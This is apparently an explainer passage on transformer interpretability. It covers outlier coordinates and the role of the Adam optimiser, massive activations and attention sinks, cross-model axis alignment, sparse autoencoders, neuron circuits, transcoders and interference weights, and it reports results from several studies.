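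The argument shows that a model *could* have been written in any basis, but not which basis training will produce. If training favored no basis, each feature would point in a random direction and contribute about $1/\sqrt{d_{model}}$ of its size to each coordinate. In Llama 3.1 8B that is 1/64, too little to make any coordinate stand out.

### Outlier coordinates

Tim Dettmers found that some coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers, or 2–5% of its coordinates.

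Because the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the coordinates $x_1, \dots, x_d$ of one token's state, with mean $\mu$, it is

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

If a hidden state's axes are arbitrary, its coordinates should have a kurtosis of 3, like a normal distribution. The standard way to draw a random direction is to sample every coordinate from the same normal distribution and then rescale the vector. If each feature points in a random direction, the state is a weighted sum of such vectors, and its coordinates are also normally distributed because a sum of normal variables is normal. A single outlier can raise the kurtosis far above 3. If 1,279 coordinates follow a standard normal distribution and the last one is 20, the kurtosis is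 about 74.

The measured kurtosis was far above 3 across the layers. After a random rotation of the same states it was almost exactly 3, so the heavy tails belong to the model's own axes. (The test only works in one direction. A kurtosis of 3 would not prove that the axes are arbitrary, because the features themselves might follow a normal distribution.)

Elhage and colleagues then tried to remove the possible causes. They trained a model with RMSNorm and a single learned scale for all coordinates, so that normalisation treated every axis alike. The outliers remained, and the distribution's tails were slightly heavier, if anything. They also rotated this model's weights to test whether rounding favours the standard axes, and the loss hardly changed.

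The most informative experiment trained two models with rotations built in. In the first, every component rotated the stream by the same fixed random matrix before reading it and applied the reverse rotation when writing. In the second, each read and each write used its own random rotation. Both models reached the same loss as an ordinary one, so a transformer doesn't need aligned axes to work well.

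In both models, the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But in the model with one shared rotation, the rotated vectors that the components received had tails as heavy as those in the ordinary model, so the outliers were still aligned with the axes of the weight matrices. In the model with independent rotations, where no two layers shared axes, only small traces of the outliers remained. The outliers therefore seem to depend on many layers writing to and reading from the same axes.

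### Is the Adam optimiser responsible?

What was left was Adam, the training method. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, $m$ and $v$, and changes the weight in proportion to

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A weight with a small gradient can therefore move as far as one with a large gradient. Suppose the gradient is (3, 0.1). Leaving out the learning rate and the minus sign, plain gradient descent steps by (3, 0.1), while Adam's first step is about (1, 1). Now rotate the gradient with $R$, take the step, and rotate back. Gradient descent gives (3, 0.1) again, but Adam gives (1.4, −0.2). The second weight now moves the other way, purely because of the choice of axes.

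Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only tentatively, because they had reached that explanation by ruling out others and an unidentified mechanism could still be responsible. Kaul, Ma and colleagues tested this explanation directly in *From Attention to Activation* (2024) by training the same 130-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture with different optimisers. RMSProp is a relative of Adam that also scales each weight's step separately, and SGD is gradient descent on small batches of text. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

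| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

The two SGD models trained for eight times as many steps because SGD is much slower. This weakens the comparison, but the extra training is unlikely to have removed the outliers.

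OrthoAdam, their own optimiser, allows the cleaner comparison. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates it back. It is as fast as Adam and adjusts its steps in the same way, but along axes unrelated to those of the weights. With OrthoAdam, the kurtosis falls from 140 to 3.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) uses the same principle to predict that gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo behave the same in any basis, and that Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor do not. In its tests, a version of Adam with one scale for all coordinates needed about eight times as many steps as standard Adam, so Adam's dependence on the axes is also part of what makes it fast.

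Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) found in *S2D* that switching to Muon did little to reduce large outliers in a model already pretrained with a variant of Adam. They studied the MLP layers of vision models, so this is only indirect evidence that a late change of optimiser would fail to reduce outliers in a language model's residual stream.

The models in the table also had a single scale in their normalisation and a modified softmax, so Adam may not account for the whole effect. When Kaul and colleagues gave the OrthoAdam model ordinary layer normalisation, the kurtosis rose from 3 to 188, and with RMSNorm it rose to 381. Both had a separate learned weight for each coordinate, so normalisation can favour the axes too.

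The other reason is that architecture alone can shrink the outliers. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports models that train with Adam but have much smaller activations. It argues that outliers serve to rescale the hidden state, because a huge coordinate raises the root mean square and normalisation then shrinks all the others. Models that had another way of rescaling their states didn't need the outliers. If so, the large values exist because the states need rescaling, and Adam may explain why those values line up with coordinates.

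### Very large activations at the first token

The outliers described so far appear at all token positions, but a more extreme kind, usually called massive activations, appears at only a few. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) finds the related attention patterns mostly at the first token, and sometimes at punctuation, line breaks or light words such as "the" and "of". Kaul and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 model in the ordinary way, and its largest activation per layer averaged about 57,000 at the first token and 7,000 at the others.

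According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), massive activations occur only in the intermediate layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they arise abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that one layer's MLP writes them when a single coordinate of its input vector is large enough (or small enough, depending on the model). This is probably the clearest known case of one coordinate with a definite role, though the role has little to do with the meaning of the text.

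The usual explanation for massive activations is that they help mark attention sinks. Softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant, and a sink is a token that receives the unneeded weight. The first token is a convenient sink because every later position can attend to it. RMSNorm turns a state of (1000, 1, −1, 2) into about (2, 0.002, −0.002, 0.004), so the heads receive nearly the same vector from a sink whatever its small coordinates were.

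The modified softmax in the optimiser experiments removes the pressure by adding 1 to the denominator:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the attention score for position $j$. A head can now give low weights to every token. Kaul and colleagues tested this change and OrthoAdam separately and together, on models of about 130 million parameters, and measured the kurtosis of the hidden states:

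| Softmax | Optimiser | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| Modified | Adam | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| Modified | OrthoAdam | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

They describe the two phenomena as unrelated, and the GPT-2 columns partly support that, because changing the optimiser alone removed most of the outliers at ordinary tokens. In the Llama 2 model, though, OrthoAdam alone changed nothing. The outliers disappeared only with both changes, so either Adam or the ordinary softmax seems enough to produce them.

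A very large coordinate at a single token can distort an average of hidden states. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 at the first token of a ten-token text and 0 at the other nine. Its average is 100, so if ordinary coordinates are around 1, the text's average vector mostly reflects its first token. A decoder computes the first token's state without using later tokens, so that state is the same in every text that begins with that token. Many models put the same special token at the start of every text, which makes the averages look alike regardless of the texts' content. A plot of average vector length by layer will also show a long plateau in the middle layers that comes from one or two tokens.

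Ordinary outliers cause the same problem for similarity scores. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding a third coordinate of 10 to both raises it to 0.99. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five coordinates drove most of the variation in similarity between tokens, and that dropping a single coordinate often changed which pairs of tokens looked alike. The model's behaviour depended on these coordinates much less than the similarity scores did. They seemed to handle a few narrow things such as punctuation and position.

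The paper recommends standardising each coordinate first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Leaving out the first token is also sensible, because its massive activations would otherwise inflate the standard deviation and shrink the differences between all the other tokens to almost nothing.

### Do ordinary coordinates line up between models?

An outlier shows that training doesn't treat all axes alike, but a coordinate can be large without being informative. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) asked whether coordinates in general are more informative than random directions. They compared 12 models from six families: four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of Mamba (which has no attention), and one model each from Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Pythia.

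The method matches single coordinates between two models, A and B. Each coordinate has a response profile, which is its list of values over a set of sentences. The method pairs each coordinate in model B with the coordinate in model A whose profile has the strongest correlation with its own, positive or negative. It then measures each pair's correlation on sentences not used for matching and averages the results. Finally, it repeats these steps after randomly rotating model A's states.

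Rotating a model's hidden states preserves every distance between them, so any change in the score must come from the choice of axes. Suppose model A has one coordinate for "plural" and another for "question", which are independent and have equal variance, and model B also has a coordinate for "plural". The best match in A for B's coordinate has a correlation of 1. If we rotate A's two coordinates by 45 degrees, each becomes an equal mixture of the two properties, and the best match's correlation drops to 0.71.

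On 627 sentences, the average correlation between Pythia-160M and the other models was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small but appeared in all 12 pairs. The rotated score is this high partly because each target gets the best match out of hundreds of axes. A second Pythia-160M, trained from a different random seed, matched better overall, at 0.30, but rotation lowered its score by about as much as it did for models from other families.

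De Varda and colleagues used the same method on two other kinds of target. The first was brain activity, recorded with fMRI while people read the same sentences in two experiments. They matched each small volume of the brain's language areas with one coordinate. The second was a set of linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant people find a word.

| Target | Advantage of the model's own axes (correlation) | Higher in |
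|---|---|---|
| Another model's coordinates | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain activity, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain activity, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Correct endings on made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Correct categories ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
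| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

The brain correlations were tiny, 0.065 against 0.054 in the first experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in the second. They were this low mostly because the scans are noisy. Even the most reliable brain volumes correlated at only about 0.1 between sessions in which the same person read the same sentence.

Massive activations were a problem in this study too. The vectors for the first token, and often for a final punctuation mark, were so much longer than the rest that they inflated the results, so de Varda and colleagues left them out of each sentence's average.

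They also searched for the best possible rotation by gradient descent and tested it on held-out data. It beat the model's own axes in every model and for every target, reaching a correlation of about 0.78 for grammatical sentences and between 0.59 and 0.68 for the other linguistic properties. A single rotation could serve all the linguistic tasks at once with almost no loss, because the tasks involve only 23 separate targets and even the smallest of these models has 768 axes, enough to point a different axis at each target. The optimum is then close to what a set of linear probes would reach.

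The paper therefore calls the axes "partially canonical", meaning that they are neither arbitrary nor the model's natural units. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of a coordinate's variance, and most of that would remain after a random rotation.

De Varda and colleagues also trained linear classifiers and regressions to predict the linguistic properties from the hidden states. In all 12 models, the weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates along the model's own axes than after any of the random rotations. These were outside probes, so the result doesn't show that the model itself uses so few coordinates.

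The alignment arises mainly during training. They compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at 29 points in training, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The advantage of the models' own axes averaged 0.003 at the start, which could be chance, and 0.014 by the end. It grew most after about 60 billion tokens.

Adam is again a possible explanation. De Varda and colleagues suggest that it may cause some coordinates to receive most of their input from a few MLP neurons. Those neurons have fixed axes and can come to respond to similar things in different models, so the coordinates they feed would too. De Varda and colleagues did not test this, but one could repeat the analysis on models trained with SGD or OrthoAdam, where the advantage should shrink if they are right.

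### Is the rotation between two training runs random?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) seems to contradict this. McCann compared nine Pythia-70M models that differed only in their random seed. For each pair, he computed the rotation $R$ that brings one model's states as close as possible to the other's on the same text, and found that $R$ looked like a uniformly random rotation.

McCann trained a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few learned directions) on one model and applied it to another. From the middle layers on, it reconstructed the second model's states worse than predicting their average would. After he applied the rotation $R$, the autoencoder explained 85–99% of the states' variance. Even then, the strengths of individual directions correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 between models.

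He had three pieces of evidence that $R$ is random. The distance between $R$ and the identity matrix (the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries) averaged 31.99, close to the $\sqrt{2 \cdot 512} = 32$ expected for a random rotation of this size. The eigenvalues, which describe the angles through which $R$ turns different planes, followed the distribution for random rotations. And $R$ was only about 7% closer to the nearest permutation matrix, which reorders the coordinates, than to the identity.

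The first two tests reveal little about whether the models share axes. Suppose two models had learned exactly the same axes. We would expect them to number the axes differently, because the numbering depends on random starting weights, and $R$ would then be a permutation. If no coordinate kept its number, the distance from the identity would again be exactly 32, and the eigenvalues would usually be spread quite evenly too.

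Only the third test can detect the difference. The distance to the nearest permutation would be 0 if the axes were perfectly shared, and McCann measured 29.6, which rules out axes that are even nearly shared. He attributes the whole drop from 32 to the search for the nearest permutation, because the best of very many permutations will always fit a random matrix somewhat. A rough calculation for a random rotation gives at least 29.8, unless the search could also flip signs. The measured value may therefore reflect a slight sharing of axes, but the gap is too small to rely on.

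Both findings can hold, because the rotation between two seeds can be very nearly random as a whole and still leave each coordinate slightly more like some coordinate in the other model than chance would. A correlation advantage of 0.014 is a departure of that kind, which shows up in an average over hundreds of coordinates but could easily escape a test on the overall shape of $R$. The two studies also share a model, Pythia-70M, which is one of the five sizes in the training analysis by de Varda and colleagues.

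A coordinate's index, like a neuron's, has no meaning outside one set of weights. Within one model, a claim about a coordinate needs a comparison with random directions. If the best of Llama's 4,096 coordinates correlates with sentiment at 0.4, a fair test is to rotate the hidden states at random several times and find the best correlation among the 4,096 axes each time. If those correlations reach 0.38, the coordinate tracks sentiment only slightly better than the best random axes.

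## Are MLP neurons easier to interpret than directions in the residual stream?

Well-chosen directions in the residual stream are usually easier to describe in words than neurons are. But a few hundred neurons, and sometimes fewer than ten, can account for most of what the MLPs contribute to a simple behaviour. Researchers can also identify neurons without any extra training, whereas they usually have to train a second network to find good directions.

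### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. The usual explanation is superposition. Text has far more features (properties such as "is in French" or "mentions a bridge") than a model has dimensions, so the model represents each feature as a direction that overlaps with others.

Take three features and a vector of only two numbers, which could be two gated neurons or two coordinates of a hidden state. The model can spread the features out at equal angles:

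| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Python code | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Baseball | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The second number alone is large and positive on Python code and large and negative on text about baseball, two topics with no obvious connection. Together, the two numbers still identify the feature. A later layer can take the dot product of the vector with each of the three directions and ignore negative results. On a Python text, the dot products are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so only "Python" is left.

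This works only if the features rarely occur together. A French text about Python has the vector (0.5, 0.87), and its dot products with the three directions are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. If the text also mentions baseball, the three directions sum to zero. Real models have many more dimensions. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the dot product of two random directions is typically about 1/64 in size, so thousands of extra features can fit with little interference, provided few are active at once.

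A polysemantic neuron can still be meaningful. De Varda and colleagues point out that a unit can respond to several things yet favour particular information more than a random mixture of units would.

### Rewriting a hidden state with an SAE

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate features that overlap. An SAE is a small network with one very wide inner layer. It turns a hidden state $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f_i$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the state from them:

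$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^{enc} \cdot x + b_i^{enc}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i\, w_i^{dec}$$

Each $w_i^{dec}$ is a direction in the residual stream, and training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert w_i^{dec} \rVert$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state. The second term penalises active features, so the SAE learns to use only a few at a time. Without the factor $\lVert w_i^{dec} \rVert$, training could avoid this penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

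Suppose an SAE uses the three directions in the table as both its encoder and decoder weights, and has no biases. It encodes the Python vector as the activations (0, 1, 0) and reconstructs it exactly. It encodes the vector for French text about Python as (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right features are active, but the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), which is half as long as the original vector.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to a typo in English prose. When the researchers set this feature to three times its maximum on correct code, the model output a false error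 message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have had without the bug.

They then compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote a description of each one and used it to predict activations it had not seen. Its predictions scored significantly higher for features on average. Opus also rated how well the activating texts matched each description, and features scored higher on that too. The researchers also inspected 50 of each themselves and found that the typical neuron was active in several unrelated contexts.

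Most features were not copies of neurons. In a random sample from the smallest SAE, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. This is good evidence that the SAE found features that looking at neurons one by one would have missed. It doesn't show how many neurons a given task requires.

### Tracing a behaviour to neurons

Arora and colleagues measured that number in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four tasks in which the model has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject:

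| Start of the sentence | Correct verb |
|---|---|
| The parents | are |
| The athlete that the managers | like |
| The athlete that the managers like | does |
| The secretaries near the cars | have |

Each sentence is paired with one that switches the subject's number, such as "The parent", which needs "is". For each task, the researchers used 300 pairs to find a circuit (here, a set of neurons) and 40 other pairs to test it.

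The tests measure how far the logit of the correct verb exceeds that of the wrong one. Let $d(M)$ be the average lead in the full model $M$. Let $d(C)$ be the lead when only the circuit $C$ works normally and every other neuron is fixed at its average activation, and let $d(\varnothing)$ be the lead when all neurons are fixed. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{d(C) - d(\varnothing)}{d(M) - d(\varnothing)} \qquad\qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{d(M \setminus C) - d(\varnothing)}{d(M) - d(\varnothing)}$$

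where $M \setminus C$ is the model with the circuit's neurons fixed and the rest working. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it should help with the task. With invented leads of 5 for the full model, 1 with everything fixed, 4.6 for the circuit and 1.2 for the rest, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05.

Arora and colleagues used the same procedure to find circuits in several kinds of vector. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of coordinates of the MLP output. The researchers suggest this is because neurons have privileged axes and the output's coordinates do not. One active neuron changes nearly all 4,096 output coordinates, so a circuit needs many of them to capture that neuron's effect.

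They first ranked neurons with integrated gradients, which averages gradients taken at several points between a sentence and its partner. With this method, SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits. They then switched to RelP, which needs only one gradient, computed in a simplified copy of the model. The copy fixes the attention weights, the divisor in each RMSNorm and the sigmoid inside each SiLU at their values for that sentence. This makes the copy linear, except for the multiplication in the gated MLP.

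That multiplication would count the same effect twice. If a neuron's gate part is 3 and its up part is 4, their product is 12. Multiplying each part by its gradient gives 3 × 4 and 4 × 3, which add up to 24. RelP therefore halves the gradient at this step so that the scores add up to 12.

With RelP, about 200 neurons, counted once for each token position where they matter, gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching published SAEs for the same model. The researchers used the simplified copy only to rank the neurons and ran the tests on the original model. They got similar results when they compared neurons with SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and 9B using integrated gradients. A wider SAE did not make the circuits noticeably smaller.

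### Dallas, Texas, Austin

They also tried a task with a hidden intermediate step. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had already traced this kind of question in a different model using learned features, so it was a good test of whether the same steps could be found using neurons.

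In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. They picked out 23 neurons by hand, using existing descriptions of all the model's neurons written by a language model. The 23 neurons fell into six groups: "capital" (6 neurons), "state" (6), "Dallas" (2), "Texas" (2), "say a capital" (4) and "say Austin" (3).

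To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 and let the model continue. Every group except "state" could change the top answer, and the changes matched the labels. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state.

Neuron 8,079 in layer 23 had a large effect by itself. It belongs to the "say a capital" group, and its description mentions the word "is" in text about state capitals. On most of the 50 state-capital questions tested, scaling its activation to between zero and twice its normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

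The labels simplify what the neurons respond to. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The researchers also chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, so the example provides little evidence about how readable the other 234 are. The steering results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how well a description reads.

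### Describing a unit and counting units

Anthropic compared units by whether a person (or a model used in place of one) can describe what each unit responds to across all kinds of text. Arora and colleagues measured how few units carry one behaviour. Neurons can be hard to describe across all kinds of text even when a small number of them carry a particular behaviour.

For example, in the "secretaries" task, neuron 12,056 in layer 19 had the highest score of all the neurons at the subject's position. It is strongly negative on plural subjects in English, which makes it useful for choosing "have" over "has". It is also positive on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of the verb "to be able to". Someone would struggle to describe it from random text, but the task contains only English sentences, so those verb forms never appear. The neuron counts as one neuron in the circuit, regardless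 of how many unrelated roles it has elsewhere.

Conversely, a direction for "French" might be a single, easily described feature but get small contributions from thousands of neurons. Any account of how the model produces it would then be long.

### What SAEs miss, and what templates hide

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states. The rest may be noise, or it may contain something the model uses. Arora and colleagues included this unexplained part as a separate node in their SAE circuits. Such a node can help a circuit pass the faithfulness test, but nobody can say what it represents.

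The features also depend on the size of the SAE. One feature in a small SAE often becomes several in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. A "French" feature might become "French news" and "French recipes", so no SAE size gives an obviously complete list of features. Another problem is absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on cases that a more specific feature covers. The general feature's description then looks right but has hidden exceptions.

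The main weakness of the neuron study is its narrow set of sentences. All the examples in a task have the same structure, which hides a neuron's other roles and probably makes the circuit smaller than it would be on ordinary text. In the capitals task, the researchers also removed 12 neurons by hand because they were active on every dataset and at many positions. These neurons may well matter to the model, even if they don't help explain how it does the capitals task.

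A circuit of 200 neurons is also hard to interpret. When Arora and colleagues traced the connections among the top 1,000 neurons in the agreement tasks, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Groups of neurons on ordinary text

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used almost no templates. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict and grouped them with a clustering algorithm.

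One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, and promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". The researchers tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and used KL divergence to measure the change in next-token probabilities. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

| Change, in the six layers only | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
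| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove everything except four "always on" neurons | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 |

The "always on" neurons are those that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts. Together with the six neurons, they nearly reproduce the normal predictions even with the other 86,006 neurons in those layers set to zero. Removing only the six does more damage than removing nearly all the neurons, perhaps because the remaining neurons then push the prediction towards words that don't fit.

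Removing any one of the six neurons has almost no effect. Shilov and colleagues compare the group to a redundant vote, in which several members have to be missing before the result changes. Testing neurons one at a time would therefore have missed this group.

They found thousands of other groups, including one of eight neurons for addition and one of two neurons that makes the word "fraction" less likely. But on held-out prompts, groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer in only 10.3% of cases, and of at least twelve layers in 3.3%. Even these are partial explanations, because attention and the other MLP layers kept working normally. The study doesn't show whether, for the other prompts, the search missed the right group or the model's computation involves many neurons.

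### Building directions out of neurons

Groups of neurons can also be treated as directions. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, put the neuron activations of one layer into a table $A$ with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and looked for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

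Each column of $Z$ is a group of neurons that tend to be active together, with a weight for each neuron. $Y$ gives the strength of each group at each token. Because these strengths can't be negative, groups can only add to one another. The method also sets all but the largest weights in each group to zero.

Multiplying a group by the MLP's output matrix gives the group's direction in the residual stream. In the toy layer with histories A to C, a group made of the first two neurons in equal parts has the direction (1, 1), and so does the third neuron alone. An SAE trained on the hidden state could not tell these two sources apart, but a factorisation of the neuron activations could.

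In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the groups detected concepts about as well as published SAEs did, and were better at steering the models' text towards those concepts. GPT-4o-mini scored the steered text, and its scores agreed well with human scores on a sample of 50.

Shafran and colleagues also found groups for the days of the week that shared some of their neurons. In GPT-2 Large, they increased the activations of the shared neurons, and separately those of the neurons belonging to only one day. The table shows the resulting change in logits for three of the seven days:

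| Neurons increased | "Monday" | "Thursday" | "Sunday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in Monday's group | 2.0 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Only in Thursday's group | −0.9 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Only in Sunday's group | −0.4 | −2.0 | 2.6 |
| Shared by all seven groups | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

The shared neurons promote all seven days, and the others mostly promote their own day over the rest. A shared neuron is polysemantic in a harmless way, since the seven things it responds to are related. Shafran and colleagues argue that feature splitting in SAEs may partly reflect how models build specific concepts from shared neurons, rather than only a fault in the training. However, they tested the method with fewer than 500 groups per layer, far fewer than the millions of features in a large SAE.

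### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input using a few active features. It therefore approximates the layer's computation instead of describing a single state. Researchers adopted transcoders largely because they considered neurons too polysemantic to trace.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They counted a feature as a copy if its read and write directions both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

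For a gated neuron, one first has to decide which direction it reads, because it has both a gate input $g$ and an up input $u$. When $g$ is large and positive, SiLU hardly changes it, so the activation is close to

$$g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\right]$$

Large positive activations therefore go with a large $u+g$, and large negative ones with a large difference between $u$ and $g$. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two signs as separate units that read along $W_{up} + W_{gate}$ and $W_{up} - W_{gate}$. Separating the signs also makes neurons easier to describe. In the three-feature example, the second number would become one unit for Python and another for baseball.

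In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, copies of neurons made up 6% to 37% of the transcoder's features, and this share rose with model size. Because these features were active far more often than the rest, they accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. Copies were much rarer in the early layers of the models examined.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the texts that activated a neuron most strongly were about as coherent as those for a transcoder feature. But texts sampled from a neuron's whole activation range were clearly less coherent than those sampled the same way for a feature. A description based on a neuron's top examples can therefore be accurate for those examples but wrong for most of the text that moderately activates the neuron.

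Transcoder features detected specific phrases much better than neurons did. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. The example that activated the unit most strongly contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in almost none for neurons. Transcoders also reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. But when they kept only the strongest neurons and trained a linear correction for what was missing, the model's next-token predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to make little difference to the model's behaviour.

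This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding that 82% of SAE features had no closely matching neuron, because the two studies examined different things. Anthropic's SAE read the residual stream in the middle of the model, where a state combines the outputs of every earlier layer. A transcoder approximates one MLP, and the copies are common mainly in late layers. The studies also used different models and measures of similarity. In the last third of a model, looking at strong neuron activations may give a researcher most of what a transcoder offers, but it probably won't for early layers or rare phrases.

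### Training a model to be readable

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes the more drastic approach of training a transformer with most of its weights at zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so there are fewer paths to trace. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the network severely impaired performance on the task. Sparser weights also made the activations in the residual stream sparser.

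The result describes a new model. Its neurons may be easier to interpret than Llama's, but that doesn't explain what Llama's neurons do. The study tries to address this with "bridges", which are linear maps trained to translate between a sparse model's internal states and those of an existing dense one. Sparse weights also reduce the model's capability somewhat. Drori repeated the method and found that circuits can be small and interpretable without being faithful to the model's computation.

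### Misleading connections

The connections between units can mislead even when the units are easy to describe. If an early layer in the first example writes "French" as (1, 0) and a later layer detects baseball by reading along (−0.5, −0.87), the virtual weight between them is the dot product, −0.5. The model has no use for this connection, which exists only because the example's three feature directions had to fit into two dimensions. But from the weights alone, French text appears to suppress baseball.

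*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such connections interference weights and identifies some in a trained transformer. The model has one layer, a residual stream of 256 numbers and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting the last token, "E", after "IN".

The direct path from "IN" to the output has a virtual weight for every possible next token. The largest one promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Training didn't remove it because the weights can't be set independently. The embedding and unembedding matrices have only 2.1 million parameters between them, but they determine the virtual weights for all 16.8 million pairs of input and output tokens.

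The researchers rated each connection by its effectiveness, which is how much the weight changes the model's next-token probabilities on real text, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight. Ranked by effectiveness, "utions" drops far down the list for "IN", and the correct "E" comes second, after "T". Weight size alone was a poor guide, but for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights sensibly promoted pieces of Chinese characters.

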